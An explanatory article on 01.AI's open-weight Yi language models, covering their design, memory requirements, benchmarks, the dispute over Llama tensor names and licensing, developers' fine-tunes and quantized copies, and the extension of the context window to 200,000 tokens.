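# 01.AI's Yi models and the developers who fine-tuned them

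## What were the Yi models, and why did they suit people who fine-tune?

Yi is a family of language models for Chinese and English. The Chinese company 01.AI began publishing their weights in November 2023. The two original models, Yi-6B and Yi-34B, are named for their sizes, about 6 billion and 34 billion parameters. Kai-Fu Lee, a former Microsoft executive and co-founder of the investment firm Sinovation Ventures, founded 01.AI in March 2023. The company has since stopped building its own models, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Kai-Fu Lee stopped building AI models and started selling enterprise data infrastructure*. It now adapts other Chinese developers' models for business customers, according to TechNode's *Kai-Fu Lee's 01.AI secures Hangzhou state investment* (2026).

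### Weights, fine-tunes and the Hub

A language model is stored as a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machine and train it further. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls a model open-weight if anyone can download its weights. It uses "open source" only for models whose other essential parts, such as training data and source code, are also public under terms that let people use, study, change and share them. It adds that experts still disagree about which parts must be included. Yi is an open-weight family. 01.AI published the weights and described the training data, but didn't release the data itself.

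Pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of training, teaches a model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. The resulting base model has learned a great deal about language and many facts, but it only continues text. Given a question, it may well produce more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. A chat model is a base model trained further on example conversations so that it answers the question.

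That further training is an example of fine-tuning, which means continuing to train an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset. A full fine-tune changes every weight. Another method, which takes less compute, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of extra ones, called an adapter. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, so the model needs less memory but loses some accuracy. It doesn't teach the model any new skill. Fine-tunes, adapters and quantized copies all count as derivatives of the model they started from.

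Most of this traffic passes through the Hugging Face Hub, a website where developers upload and download models. The Hub counts downloads and shows which models others have used as a base for fine-tuning, which is why *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of open-model adoption, gets its main data there. Hugging Face (2026) reported that the Hub had 13 million users and more than 2 million public models in 2025. It also described individuals and small groups who specialize in quantizing, adapting and redistributing other people's base models, and Yi turned out to be convenient for them.

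### The releases

01.AI put the base models out first and its own chat models three weeks later.

| Date | Release |
|---|---|
| 2 November 2023 | Yi-6B and Yi-34B, base models with a context window of 4,096 tokens |
| 5 November 2023 | Yi-6B-200K and Yi-34B-200K, base models with a window of about 200,000 tokens |
| 23 November 2023 | Yi-6B-Chat and Yi-34B-Chat, each also in 8-bit and 4-bit copies |
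| 23 January 2024 | Yi-VL-6B and Yi-VL-34B, which also take images |
| 6 March 2024 | Yi-9B, a base model grown from Yi-6B |
| 13 May 2024 | Yi-1.5, further-trained versions at 6B, 9B and 34B |

The context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once. *Yi* (Young, Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024), the technical report on how 01.AI built the models, did not come out until 8 March 2024, so the first developers to use the models worked from the weights and a short description.

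### A model sized for one graphics card

Young and colleagues at 01.AI chose 34 billion parameters because they wanted a model that could run on a consumer graphics card such as Nvidia's RTX 4090, which has 24 GB of memory, but was still large enough for complex reasoning.

Models normally store each weight in 16 bits, or two bytes, so 34 billion weights take about 68 GB. At 4 bits, or half a byte each, they take 17 GB. 01.AI lists slightly higher minimum requirements, 72 GB for the ordinary chat model and 20 GB for the 4-bit one, because a running model also needs memory for things other than its weights. The 4-bit version therefore fits on a 24 GB card with some room to spare. A 70-billion-parameter model is too large for that card even at 4 bits, because its weights alone need 35 GB.

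Part of the extra memory holds the text in progress, and here a detail of the architecture matters. Yi is a standard transformer, with code that 01.AI based on that of Meta's Llama models. In a transformer, each layer looks back over earlier tokens by means of "attention heads". For every token it stores two vectors per head, a key and a value, so that it need not compute them again. In the original design each head that does the looking (a query head) has its own keys and values. Under grouped-query attention, several query heads share one set. Yi-34B has 60 layers and 56 query heads but only 8 key-value heads, each 128 numbers wide, so at 16 bits one token of text costs

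2 × 60 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 245,760 bytes,

or about 1 GB for a full window of 4,096 tokens. With 56 sets of keys and values the same window would take 7 GB. Added to 17 GB of weights, that would fill the card before anything else had gone in. Meta had used grouped-query attention only in the 70B version of Llama 2, its open-weight family of July 2023, and had left the 7B and 13B versions with full attention. 01.AI used it in both sizes and saw no loss of quality in the 6B model.

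Yi-34B also filled a gap in the market between Llama 2's downloadable 13B and 70B models. Meta had trained a 34B version, but *Llama 2* (2023), the paper that introduced the family, reports that Meta delayed its release for lack of time to red-team it (attack it in search of unsafe behaviour). The 13B model left memory to spare on one good gaming card, while the 70B was too large to fit. Yi-34B's memory needs fell between the two.

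*Yi* reports "almost no performance drop" from 4-bit compression, and its measurements roughly support this for the 34B model, which needed compressing to fit on the card. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of academic subjects, Yi-34B-Chat fell from 73.5 to 72.4 when the prompt included five worked examples. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, it fell from 76.0 to 74.0 with four examples. Its largest loss was about three points, on a reasoning test without examples. The claim holds less well for Yi-6B-Chat, which already fit on the card uncompressed and dropped from 44.9 to 38.4 on GSM8K.

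### More training than the size called for

With a fixed amount of computation, a developer can train a larger model on less text or a smaller one on more. Earlier research had worked out the compute-optimal split, which produces the best model for that amount of computation. For a model of Yi-34B's size, Young and colleagues put the compute-optimal amount of text at around 1 trillion tokens. They trained Yi-34B on 3.1 trillion, or about 91 tokens for each parameter.

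Training a small model on so many tokens is a sensible choice for an open-weight release, where other people do nearly all the later computation. 01.AI did the extra training once, and everyone who later ran or fine-tuned the model benefited from its small size. The choice is wasteful by the compute-optimal standard, which counts only the computation used in training, because the same amount could have produced a somewhat better and larger model. According to the report, the models were still improving at 3.1 trillion tokens.

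The training text was in English and Chinese, and 01.AI filtered it heavily. The team started from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and removed documents first by rules (blocked sites, garbled text, repeated lines) and then with trained classifiers, one of which favoured pages that resembled Wikipedia in quality. Chinese pages needed particular care because more of them contained pornography and gambling. Another classifier removed toxic material, which 01.AI defined to include political propaganda as well as violence. The team then removed near-identical documents, followed by passages repeated within and across documents. Young and colleagues say they preferred 3 trillion well-processed tokens to 10 trillion without extensive filtering, and they credit the models' performance mainly to this data cleaning. That is plausible, but they did not train a second Yi on less carefully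 cleaned text, so nobody outside can separate the effect of the filtering from that of the amount of text.

### What the base models were good and bad at

In the scores below, from early 2024, *Yi* compares the base models with Llama 2 70B and Qwen-14B, a smaller open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

| Benchmark | Content | Yi-6B | Yi-34B | Llama 2 70B | Qwen-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
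| MMLU | academic subjects, English | 63.2 | 76.3 | 69.7 | 66.7 |
| CMMLU | academic subjects, Chinese | 75.5 | 83.7 | 53.3 | 71.0 |
| BBH | hard reasoning puzzles | 42.8 | 54.3 | 64.9 | 53.4 |
| GSM8K | school arithmetic | 32.5 | 67.2 | 56.8 | 61.3 |
| MATH | competition mathematics | 4.6 | 14.4 | 13.5 | 24.8 |
| HumanEval | writing short programs | 15.9 | 23.2 | 31.7 | 32.3 |
| MBPP | basic programming tasks | 26.3 | 41.0 | 45.0 | 48.9 |

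Yi-34B scored higher on tests of knowledge than a Llama model twice its size, by 6.6 points in English and 30 in Chinese. Meta's 34B model, which was withheld, had scored 62.6 on MMLU. Yi-34B scored more than ten points below the larger Llama on BBH, a reasoning test, and it was poor at programming. On HumanEval, a coding test, even Mistral 7B, a French model about a fifth as large, beat it by 30.5 to 23.2. These comparisons are uneven because 01.AI copied published scores where they existed and ran its own tests where they did not, and its report warns that differences in prompts and scoring can shift results significantly. A gap of a point or two therefore means little, but the gaps on BBH and HumanEval are too wide to dismiss that way, and 01.AI published them although they were unfavorable to its own model.

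01.AI says the models were weak at programming and mathematics because it deliberately kept large amounts of code and mathematics out of pre-training, believing that later training could add both skills. Yi-9B was a partial test of this. The team copied 16 of Yi-6B's 32 layers, inserted the copies to make a deeper model, and trained it on about 800 billion more tokens, with extra code towards the end. HumanEval rose from 15.9 to 39.0, well above the 34B model, and GSM8K rose from 32.5 to 52.3. The added layers alone did not improve HumanEval, since the deeper model scored slightly lower than Yi-6B before the new training.

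So later training could fix the weakness. But that training took 800 billion tokens, a quarter of the original pre-training run and far more than a hobbyist or a small company could pay for, and we can't tell from Yi-9B how much of the gain a modest fine-tune would have produced. Someone who wanted a coding assistant in November 2023 had better models to start from. Yi-34B was more attractive for work that drew on general knowledge, reading and conversation, especially in Chinese.

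### 01.AI's chat models, and the room they left

Young and colleagues at 01.AI did their own fine-tuning with fewer than 10,000 dialogues. The company's machine-learning engineers wrote or checked each one and revised them over several rounds as users reported problems. In early trials, this set gave better results than public collections of several hundred thousand entries. The engineers also tried different proportions of material such as mathematics and creative writing until they found a mixture that worked.

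The training run lasted 300 steps, with 64 sequences of at most 4,096 tokens in each step. The total was no more than 79 million tokens, roughly one forty-thousandth of what the base model had already been trained on. The model learned only from the answers in the dialogues. 01.AI released the chat models after this stage, without the reinforcement learning that many developers add next, and warned that their more varied answers could also contain more invented facts.

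01.AI had already done nearly all the computation in training the base models, so developers mostly had to assemble good examples. A full fine-tune still required expensive hardware. Weights, gradients and optimizer states commonly take about 16 bytes per parameter during training, or about 544 GB for Yi-34B, which is consistent with 01.AI's advice to use eight 80 GB GPUs. Adapters greatly reduced the memory required. Yi-6B was easier still to fine-tune. With 01.AI's sample script and settings, a developer could turn it into a basic chat model in about 20 minutes on a machine with four GPUs.

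Some developers fine-tuned Yi-34B-Chat, which 01.AI suggested for those with little data. It suggested the base model for those with more than about 10,000 examples. 01.AI had trained the chat model to answer mostly in one format, with an introduction, a body (usually in bullet points) and a conclusion. It had also included examples on safety topics from self-harm to cybersecurity, along with simulated attempts to get round the rules. A developer who wanted a novelist, a role-playing partner or an assistant with different limits would first have had to train against those habits. The base model was easier to shape because it had no such habits. 01.AI had filtered some harmful text out of its training data but had not trained it in what to refuse, so safety was up to the developers who fine-tuned it.

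The order of release also helped. 01.AI released the base models on 2 November 2023 and the chat models on 23 November, so in between, people who wanted a conversational Yi on their own machines had to make one or find someone who had. 01.AI soon changed its own method. For the chat versions of Yi-1.5, six months later, it trained the base models on another 500 billion tokens and then fine-tuned them on 3 million examples, up from fewer than 10,000 for the original chat models.

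## Was Yi built on Meta's Llama, and could others build freely on Yi?

Yi has the same architecture as Llama 2, but when 01.AI first published the models, it gave two of the tensors in every layer its own names, which stopped software written for Llama from loading them. Developers noticed within days. A request to change the names led to an argument about Meta's licence and, three months later, to a newspaper's claim that 01.AI had built its model on Meta's.

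### Two names

A program that runs a language model finds each tensor by name. In Llama, every layer rescales the numbers passing through it twice, once before the attention step and once before the step that follows. The two sets of scaling factors are called `input_layernorm` and `post_attention_layernorm` in Llama, but 01.AI called them `ln1` and `ln2`. As a result, Llama software did not recognise the names of 120 tensors across Yi-34B's 60 layers. Those tensors held about 860,000 of the model's 34 billion numbers (120 × 7,168).

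Yi ran as published because 01.AI supplied its own model code with the weights. But users had to turn on `trust_remote_code`, which lets a computer run code downloaded with a model, and any tool with its own Llama code needed a patch. ExLlamaV2, a program for running quantized models on gaming cards, soon had a patch that swapped the names whenever a model's settings file identified it as Yi. A developer who compared the patch with 01.AI's code found no other change to the architecture but said there might be one. The vocabulary was new and twice the size of Llama's, but it loaded without trouble.

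On Yi-34B's Hugging Face discussion page, Eric Hartford, who makes the Dolphin fine-tunes and posts as ehartford, thanked 01.AI for an excellent model and asked it to adopt Llama's names. He argued that matching names would be valuable because so many people had invested in tools for Llama. He was sure that others would republish Yi with the names changed if 01.AI did nothing, so he thought it better to change the official version before many people started using it. Another developer added that existing training tools would then work better, which would bring more fine-tunes and wider use.

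The developer chargoddard converted Yi-34B to the Llama format, as Hartford had predicted someone would. The hosting company Featherless' page for the converted model, *chargoddard/Yi-34B-Llama* (2023), dates it to 6 November, four days after 01.AI's release. The model ran in standard Llama code without `trust_remote_code`, although its tokenizer (the part that splits text into tokens) could still need that option. By 11 November, a video tutorial showed how to install a "Llamafied" copy of the long-context Yi-34B-200K on a Windows laptop.

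Richard Lin, 01.AI's open-source director, replied to Hartford on 14 November, agreeing to the change and apologising. He explained that 01.AI's engineers had renamed parts of the code during training experiments and had forgotten to change them back before the release. He invited Hartford to submit the correction himself. The next day 01.AI uploaded new weight files with the note "compatible with Llama".

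By then the Chinese press had picked up the story, and one participant in the thread said many people saw an attempt to get round Meta's licence. TechNode reported that 01.AI had told Chinese outlets its design was based on the proven structure of GPT. In the South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech unicorn 01.AI admits ‘oversight’ in changing name of AI model*, the company denied intending to hide the model's source.

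Nobody outside 01.AI can check why its engineers chose the names, but the names would have been a poor disguise. The company had published the model code next to the weights, so anyone could compare it with Llama's, and the odd names only made Yi harder to use. The complaint about credit is stronger. An entrepreneur in Hangzhou told the newspaper that developers should acknowledge an architecture they reuse, much as researchers cite a paper. 01.AI's project page now thanks the Llama community and has a section on Yi's relation to Llama.

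### Would Llama's names bring Llama's licence?

Some people in the thread thought the correction would cause legal trouble. The user JosephusCheung made the longest argument, based on Meta's licence for Llama 2. That licence covers "Llama Materials", which include Meta's code for running and training the models as well as the weights. It forbids using those materials to improve any other large language model, except Llama 2 and its derivatives. An official Yi in Llama's format would run on Llama code, so JosephusCheung argued that 01.AI would either be in breach or have to accept that Yi was a derivative of Llama.

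Accepting that would have required 01.AI to pass on Meta's rule that a company with more than 700 million monthly users must ask Meta for permission. Meta's licence also leaves the rights in a modified model with whoever modified it, so on this reading 01.AI could no longer claim to be the sole owner of the Yi models, as its licence did. JosephusCheung thought this would be good for the community, but that 01.AI should know what it was giving up.

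Hartford answered that Meta's licence covered the trained weights, not the architecture, which Meta had openly published. He compared the case to the many services that accept requests in OpenAI's format without being bound by OpenAI's terms.

Hartford was wrong about the scope of the licence, since the definition that JosephusCheung quoted includes code. But that definition covers only what Meta distributes through its download page. Most people who run a Llama-format model with Hugging Face's tools use the company's open-source Transformers library, which has its own implementation of Llama. A contributor to that implementation said in the thread that the team had made sure it was not subject to Meta's licence. Renaming two tensors per layer to work with that implementation would therefore not bring Yi under the licence.

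That seems to answer the objection for anyone who loads Yi through Transformers, but it doesn't establish which code 01.AI worked from when it trained the models. *Yi* says only that the code is "based on LLaMA's implementation", without specifying whether that means Meta's own files or someone else's version. If 01.AI used Meta's files, the clause about improving other models could have become an issue between the two companies.

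After the correction, JosephusCheung assumed in *Ownership of Yi model derivatives* that 01.AI had now made Yi a derivative of Llama, and asked the company to clarify its ownership of models derived from Yi. 01.AI replied that Yi was not a derivative of Llama, and that the settings file named a Llama model class only because Yi used the Llama architecture.

### What the New York Times claimed

On 21 February 2024 the New York Times used 01.AI as an example in an article on China's dependence on American AI technology. The newspaper reported that some of the technology in 01.AI's system came from Llama, and that the company had then built on it by "training its system with new data to make it more powerful". Readers would naturally take this to mean that 01.AI had downloaded and fine-tuned Meta's model. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that has released its own language models, responded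 that the newspaper had misread Hartford's thread. Whether Yi was "built on" Llama depends on which part of the model is meant.

The architecture is Llama's, but little in it began with Meta. EleutherAI traced the features that distinguish Llama 2 from the original transformer of 2017:

- Google researchers introduced SwiGLU, a function applied inside each layer, in 2020, and grouped-query attention in 2023.
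- Zhuiyi Technology, a Chinese company, published rotary position embeddings, which help a model track how far apart two tokens are, in 2021.
- Several groups, one of them made up of Chinese academics and Microsoft Research Asia, proposed rescaling the numbers before each step of a layer, which is what the two renamed tensors do.

All of this was in published papers, so Llama 2 gave 01.AI no architectural idea that it could not have found elsewhere.

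Yi's debt to Llama is clearer in the code. 01.AI's own researchers describe Yi's design as a list of modifications to Llama: grouped-query attention at both sizes, a resized feed-forward layer (the step after attention) and an adjusted setting in the position embeddings for long texts. Llama software could already handle all of these, which is why Yi ran in it once the names matched. Given the researchers' account of their code, EleutherAI went too far in concluding that Yi-34B was no more built on Llama 2 than on other language models, including Google's PaLM, which Google never released. Starting from working code must have saved 01.AI some effort, as the company acknowledges on its project page. But Meta had not released the software and infrastructure it used to train Llama from scratch, so 01.AI had to build its own.

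If 01.AI trained Yi's weights from scratch, as it says, the New York Times' account is wrong about them. The larger model's dimensions support the company's claim. Yi-34B's layers are 7,168 numbers wide, and no Llama model Meta had released had that width, so 01.AI cannot simply have copied the weights across. Yi-6B is less clear because it has the same width and number of layers as Llama 2 7B, but its vocabulary is twice as large, and each layer has 4 sets of keys and values where the Llama model has 32. None of this is proof, because a determined engineer could reshape one model's weights to fit another. However, nobody in Hartford's thread offered evidence that 01.AI had done so.

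Meta did not release Llama 2's training data, so 01.AI could not have copied it. Meta disclosed only that the text came from publicly available sources and excluded data from Meta's own products and from some sites with a lot of personal information. EleutherAI considers data the main reason that language models differ. Hartford had told the South China Morning Post in November that models could share an architecture and still have learned from completely different data.

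The New York Times was right that some of Yi's technology came from Llama, but very probably wrong that 01.AI had taken Meta's system and trained it on new data. EleutherAI called the mistake understandable because reading the thread correctly takes a good deal of background. It took no position on the wider competition between the United States and China. Yi is a fair example of a Chinese company adopting a format that an American company had made standard, but not of one retraining an American model. EleutherAI pointed out that Meta also gained from the format's adoption, because a developer who departed from Llama's layout and names was now at a disadvantage.

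### Yi's own terms

Developers building on Yi also had to follow 01.AI's licence terms. In November 2023 the company licensed its code under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with few conditions, but set stricter terms for the weights. Version 2.0 of those terms, dated 4 November, required written permission before any commercial use.

Approval was slow at first. In *How long does it take to approve the license application for commercial?*, doffery reported hearing nothing a week after applying. Lin replied that 01.AI had now approved the applications, that commercial use was free, and that under new terms a completed form would be enough. 01.AI published those terms on 23 November, with the general rules in *Yi Series Models Community License Agreement* (2023) and the rules for businesses in *01.AI Yi Model Commercial License Application* (2023). In May 2024 it replaced both with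 Apache 2.0.

| | Community licence, v2.1 | Commercial licence, v1.0 | Apache 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing a free fine-tune | Allowed, with credit to 01.AI, a note of the changes and a copy of the licence | Covers commercial use | Allowed, with a copy of the licence and a note of the changes |
| Commercial use | Only after registering | Allowed, free of charge | Allowed without registering |
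| Products that compete with Yi | No specific rule | Forbidden if substantially similar | Allowed |
| Military use | Forbidden | Forbidden | No specific rule |
| Duration | 01.AI could revoke it | Permanent, if the user sent a notice every two years | Permanent and irrevocable |

Hobbyists and academics could fine-tune or quantize Yi and share the results from the start. 01.AI defined derivatives very broadly, including models trained on text generated by Yi even if they contained none of Yi's weights.

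The licence was riskier for commercial users. A fine-tuner could not pass on a commercial licence, so a company that wanted to use someone else's fine-tune of Yi in a product had to register with 01.AI. The rule against competing products was also vague. It did not specify how similar a product could be to 01.AI's own, and a general assistant fine-tuned from Yi-34B does much the same job as Yi-34B-Chat. If 01.AI ended a licence, the user had to stop using the model and any derivatives and destroy all copies. Chinese law governed disputes. However, registered users owned the intellectual property in the derivatives they made, and later changes to the terms did not affect rights they already had.

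Lin said 01.AI wanted to know who was using Yi commercially and for what, so that it could work with them. He acknowledged that open-source licences, as the Open Source Initiative defines them, do not require users to report this. One user asked why 01.AI didn't make the model open source if it was going to approve everyone anyway. Another, migtissera, warned that many people would avoid Yi because of the disclosure rule and that fewer restrictions would win more users. Lin answered that the rule affected only commercial users, who were a minority.

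01.AI later accepted the critics' position and released Yi-1.5 under Apache 2.0 on 13 May 2024. The file histories on the Hub show that it switched the original models to the same licence on 30 May, almost seven months after their release. From then on, a company could sell a product based on Yi, or on someone's fine-tune of it, without telling 01.AI.

01.AI could not edit other people's model pages, however, so existing fine-tunes kept the old licence label until their makers changed it. In *Update README.md with license information*, Chen-01AI, a member of the company's developer-relations staff, sent the fine-tuner jondurbin a ready-made correction and recommended naming the specific Yi model behind each derivative. Jondurbin had made so many derivatives that Chen offered to hold back the other corrections to avoid flooding his inbox. In *license update*, Chen made a similar request to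 the developer DachengZhang. Both developers accepted the change.

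## What did developers make from Yi-34B and Yi-6B?

Developers turned Yi's base models into assistants and compressed them to run on home computers, and one research group adapted Yi-34B to read images. 01.AI made the long-text versions itself. Much of the outside work relied on fine-tuning methods that need less hardware, because few hobbyists own the machines to retrain all 34 billion weights.

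### Assistants within two weeks

One of the earliest fine-tunes was Eric Hartford's Dolphin 2.2 Yi-34B. It was out by 14 November 2023, when the software company Second State posted a video on running it on small devices or as a private substitute for OpenAI's service. 01.AI had released the base model twelve days earlier and released its own chat models nine days later. It uploaded weights with Llama's tensor names the day after the video, so Hartford must have worked from the original files or someone's conversion. Nous Research, an American developer of open models, made another instruction fine-tune, Nous Hermes 2 Yi-34B, which later became the base for the image model.

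Chinese developers were just as active. All but two of the nearly forty written tutorials that 01.AI lists for Yi are in Chinese. Three days after Yi-VL's release, ModelScope, Alibaba's counterpart to the Hugging Face Hub, published a guide to running and fine-tuning it, and it published one for Yi-1.5 on the day that model came out. A video from 21 December 2023 presented a fine-tune of Yi-6B as a way for a company to train its own language model. In January 2024 Yaowei Zheng of Beihang University in Beijing explained how to turn Yi-6B into an agent, a model that can call outside tools, in three hours on a single graphics card. The guide used LLaMA-Factory, a free program by Zheng and colleagues that lets people fine-tune models without writing code.

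01.AI invited people to add their own work to its list, so the list is better evidence of how soon people used Yi and what machines they ran it on than of how many people used it.

### What fine-tuning cost

01.AI recommended eight 80 GB GPUs for a full fine-tune of Yi-34B. Its sample script used only four, but it moved part of the load to the computer's main memory, of which it needed more than 900 GB.

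Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of this expense. The adapter that *LoRA* (2021) describes is a pair of small matrices beside each weight matrix that the developer wants to change. The model then uses

W + B × A

in place of the original matrix W. In Yi-34B, the matrix that produces the queries in each layer measures 7,168 by 7,168, so it holds 51.4 million numbers. If the developer chooses a rank of 16, B measures 7,168 by 16 and A measures 16 by 7,168. Together they hold 229,376 numbers, less than half a percent of the original. Their product is still a full-sized matrix, but a constrained one, because every column is a mixture of the same 16 columns. LoRA therefore works well only if the change a model needs is fairly simple.

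Adding such pairs to all four attention matrices in all 60 layers would mean training about 43 million numbers, or roughly one eight-hundredth of the model. Training then takes less memory because the computer keeps gradients and optimizer states only for those 43 million. A developer can also publish the adapter alone, as a file of under 100 MB, for people who already have the 68 GB model. Anyone who prefers a single model can add B × A to W, and the result runs as fast as the original.

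The original weights still take up 68 GB. QLoRA, a variant of LoRA, shrinks them by quantizing them to 4 bits before training the adapter. *LlamaFactory* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared these methods on Llama 2, using perplexity to measure quality. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts text better.

| Method | Memory, 7B | Perplexity, 7B | Memory, 13B | Perplexity, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
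| No fine-tuning | – | 7.53 | – | 6.66 |
| Full fine-tune | 38.7 GB | 5.56 | – | – |
| GaLore | 15.4 GB | 5.88 | 28.9 GB | 5.72 |
| LoRA | 16.3 GB | 5.81 | 30.1 GB | 5.75 |
| QLoRA | 7.5 GB | 5.91 | 12.6 GB | 5.81 |

On the 7B model, LoRA achieved 87% of the improvement of a full fine-tune, and QLoRA achieved 82%. The full fine-tune used less than the 108 GB of memory it would have needed at the usual 16 bytes per parameter. QLoRA was slower than LoRA, processing about a third fewer tokens per second on the 13B model.

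If memory grows in proportion to model size, the 13B results imply that fine-tuning Yi-34B would take about 80 GB with LoRA and 33 GB with QLoRA. LoRA would only just fit on one large data-centre card, while QLoRA would fit on a 40 GB card or could be split across two gaming cards. Zheng and colleagues give a best case of 0.6 bytes per parameter, at which Yi-34B would need 21 GB and fit on a single RTX 4090. That figure looks optimistic for ordinary use, because their own QLoRA run on the 13B model used nearly 1 byte per parameter.

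Yi-6B was small enough for a home user to fine-tune every weight. A Chinese video from March 2024 showed this on one RTX 4090 using GaLore, a method that saves memory by compressing the gradients. GaLore needed 15.4 GB of memory for the slightly larger 7B Llama.

### Copies for smaller machines

Making a quantized copy is much easier than fine-tuning, because the usual methods convert finished weights without retraining them. 01.AI's 8-bit copy of Yi-34B-Chat scored about the same as the original (73.7 against 73.5 on MMLU and 75.7 against 76.0 on GSM8K), but at 38 GB it needed two gaming graphics cards.

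Users found ways to run Yi-34B-Chat on older equipment. In December 2023, one user ran it at 21 words per second on four RTX 2080 Ti graphics cards, which had come out five years earlier and have 11 GB of memory each. It ran at 23 words per second on two newer RTX 3090s. Others used llama.cpp, a program that runs compressed models on ordinary computers and can split the work between the graphics card and the main processor.

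Some copies used fewer than 4 bits per weight. 01.AI's llama.cpp instructions show how to run a user-made "2-bit" copy of Yi-6B-Chat on a MacBook Pro with 16 GB of memory. Its weights took up 2.6 GB rather than the 1.5 GB expected at 2 bits per weight, because such formats store some numbers at higher precision. Yi-6B-Chat had already become much worse at arithmetic at 4 bits, so a copy this small was better suited to trying the model out than to serious work.

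### An image model built on a fine-tune

In January 2024, LLaVA (2024), a research group with members at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, ByteDance and elsewhere, released LLaVA-NeXT-34B, a model that answers questions about images. The group started from Nous Hermes 2 Yi-34B rather than directly from 01.AI's weights. It added an image encoder with 0.3 billion parameters and a small connector that converts the encoder's output into a form the language model can use. It trained the connector on 558,000 samples and then the whole model on another 760,000.

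Training LLaVA-NeXT-34B took about 30 hours on 32 A100 GPUs, or 960 GPU-hours. A week earlier, 01.AI had released its own image model, Yi-VL-34B, after training it on 128 A100s for about 10 days. That took roughly 30,700 GPU-hours, 32 times as many. Yet LLaVA-NeXT-34B scored 44.7 on the test portion of MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images, and Yi-VL-34B scored 41.6. LLaVA-NeXT-34B's lead on the validation portion is uncertain, because the LLaVA group has published scores of 51.1, 49.7 and 46.7 for it, against 45.9 for Yi-VL-34B. 01.AI had itself modelled Yi-VL on the LLaVA group's earlier work.

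The group used the same image data with several language models, which gives an idea of what Yi contributed. On MMBench, a test of image understanding with English and Chinese versions, the scores were:

| Language model | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 68.7 | 61.2 |
| Vicuna 13B (a Llama 2 fine-tune) | 70.0 | 64.4 |
| Nous Hermes 2 Yi-34B | 79.3 | 79.0 |

All the image training was in English, yet the Yi version scored almost as well when the questions were in Chinese, while the other two models lost between five and eight points. The Yi version's greater size probably explains much of its lead in English, but its very small drop in Chinese is most likely due to 01.AI's bilingual pre-training.

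The LLaVA group listed bilingual ability and flexible commercial terms among its reasons for choosing Yi-34B, although businesses still had to register with 01.AI at the time. NVIDIA later included the image model in its catalogue (NVIDIA, *liuhaotian / llava-v1.6-34b*). By May 2024 the group had moved on to Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen1.5, and LLaVA (2024) called Yi-34B "the leading LLM of that time". Yi-34B was still competitive in the group's comparison of language models, where the Yi version scored 46.7 on MMMU and a version with the 72B Qwen1.5 scored 46.4.

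### How 01.AI extended the window to 200,000 tokens

01.AI trained the original models on sequences of 4,096 tokens, so training never required them to connect passages further apart than that. To make the 200K versions, the company adjusted how the models represent position and then trained them further on longer texts.

Yi represents position by rotation. In each attention head, it treats the 128 numbers of a query or key as 64 pairs and turns each pair through an angle that grows with the token's position. For pair i, counting from 0 to 63, the angle at position m is

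m × b^(−2i/128),

where b is a setting called the base frequency. When the model compares a query with a key, the result depends on the difference between their angles, and so on how far apart the two tokens are. A higher b makes the pairs turn more slowly. At Llama 2's setting of 10,000, the slowest pair makes a full turn in about 54,000 tokens. At 5 million, the setting in Yi-6B-Chat, it takes about 25 million.

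This adjustment came from Meta. In *Effective Long-Context Scaling of Foundation Models*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked Llama 2 to repeat the first sentence of a long text. With the original setting, the model could not attend to tokens more than about 4,000 to 6,000 back, even after extensive training on long texts. They suspected that the rotation made attention to distant tokens fade too quickly, and raising the base frequency reduced the problem. *CoPE* (2026) still says that long-context models often need their rotation frequencies changed and then further training on long sequences.

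Researchers disagreed about how much of that training a model needs. Xiong and colleagues used 400 billion tokens. In *Data Engineering for Scaling Language Models to 128K Context* (2024), Fu, Panda and colleagues thought that a model mostly learned to use distant information in ordinary pre-training and needed only a little more training to "unlock" the skill. They trained Llama 2 7B on 5 billion tokens, which took five days on eight A100s. The resulting model scored 88.0 at finding a sentence hidden in texts of up to 128,000 tokens, compared with 70.0 for the best earlier Llama 2 derivative in their comparison. 01.AI held the same view and reported that 1 to 2 billion tokens were enough to lower the model's prediction error across the whole window.

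For the additional training, 01.AI combined some of its original data with long documents, mostly books, and with artificial exercises in which the model had to recite the relevant passage from several documents and then answer a question about them. 01.AI said it mostly followed Fu and colleagues, but they had warned against simply adding more books. In their experiments, extra books made the model worse at other kinds of text, and favouring longer documents within every type of source worked better. 01.AI may have limited that harm by including its original data.

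*Yi* gives the amount of data for this training as 10 billion tokens in one passage and 5 billion in another. The passages may describe different versions of the model, since 01.AI retrained Yi-34B-200K in March 2024, but *Yi* does not explain the difference. It also converts 5 billion tokens, in batches of 4 million, into 100 training steps. The correct number is 1,250, and 100 steps would cover only 400 million tokens, so anyone trying to repeat 01.AI's work would have to guess which figures to trust. Fu and colleagues made a smaller error with the same token count and batch size, and got 2,000 steps.

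01.AI kept full attention, in which every token can draw on every earlier one, rather than a scheme that skips some of them to save computation. Long texts therefore took a lot of computation to process, but Llama software could run the 200K models without new attention code. The models lost little of their ability on short texts, with Yi-34B's MMLU score falling from 76.3 to 75.6 and Yi-6B's from 63.2 to 61.7.

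### How much of the window was usable

Memory was the main obstacle for home users. Yi-34B stores 245,760 bytes of keys and values per token, so a full window of 200,000 tokens takes

245,760 × 200,000 bytes = 49 GB

on top of the 68 GB of weights. With working space included, 01.AI lists a requirement of 200 GB and suggests four 80 GB cards. On a 24 GB gaming card, the 4-bit weights leave at most 7 GB, enough for about 28,000 tokens, and in practice fewer. Storing the keys and values in 8 bits, as 01.AI did in its own service, would double that. Yi-6B needs only 65,536 bytes per token, or 13 GB for the full window, which made its 200K version more practical at home. A video of January 2024 recommended it for writing stories on a Windows computer.

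01.AI used the needle-in-a-haystack test to check how well Yi-34B-200K used its long context. The test hides one sentence in a long document and asks the model to repeat it. In March 2024, 01.AI announced that further training had raised the model's score from 89.3% to 99.8%. The new score is less impressive than it looks because 01.AI had trained the model to recite relevant passages, which is close to what the test measures. The company itself considered this level of retrieval relatively easy.

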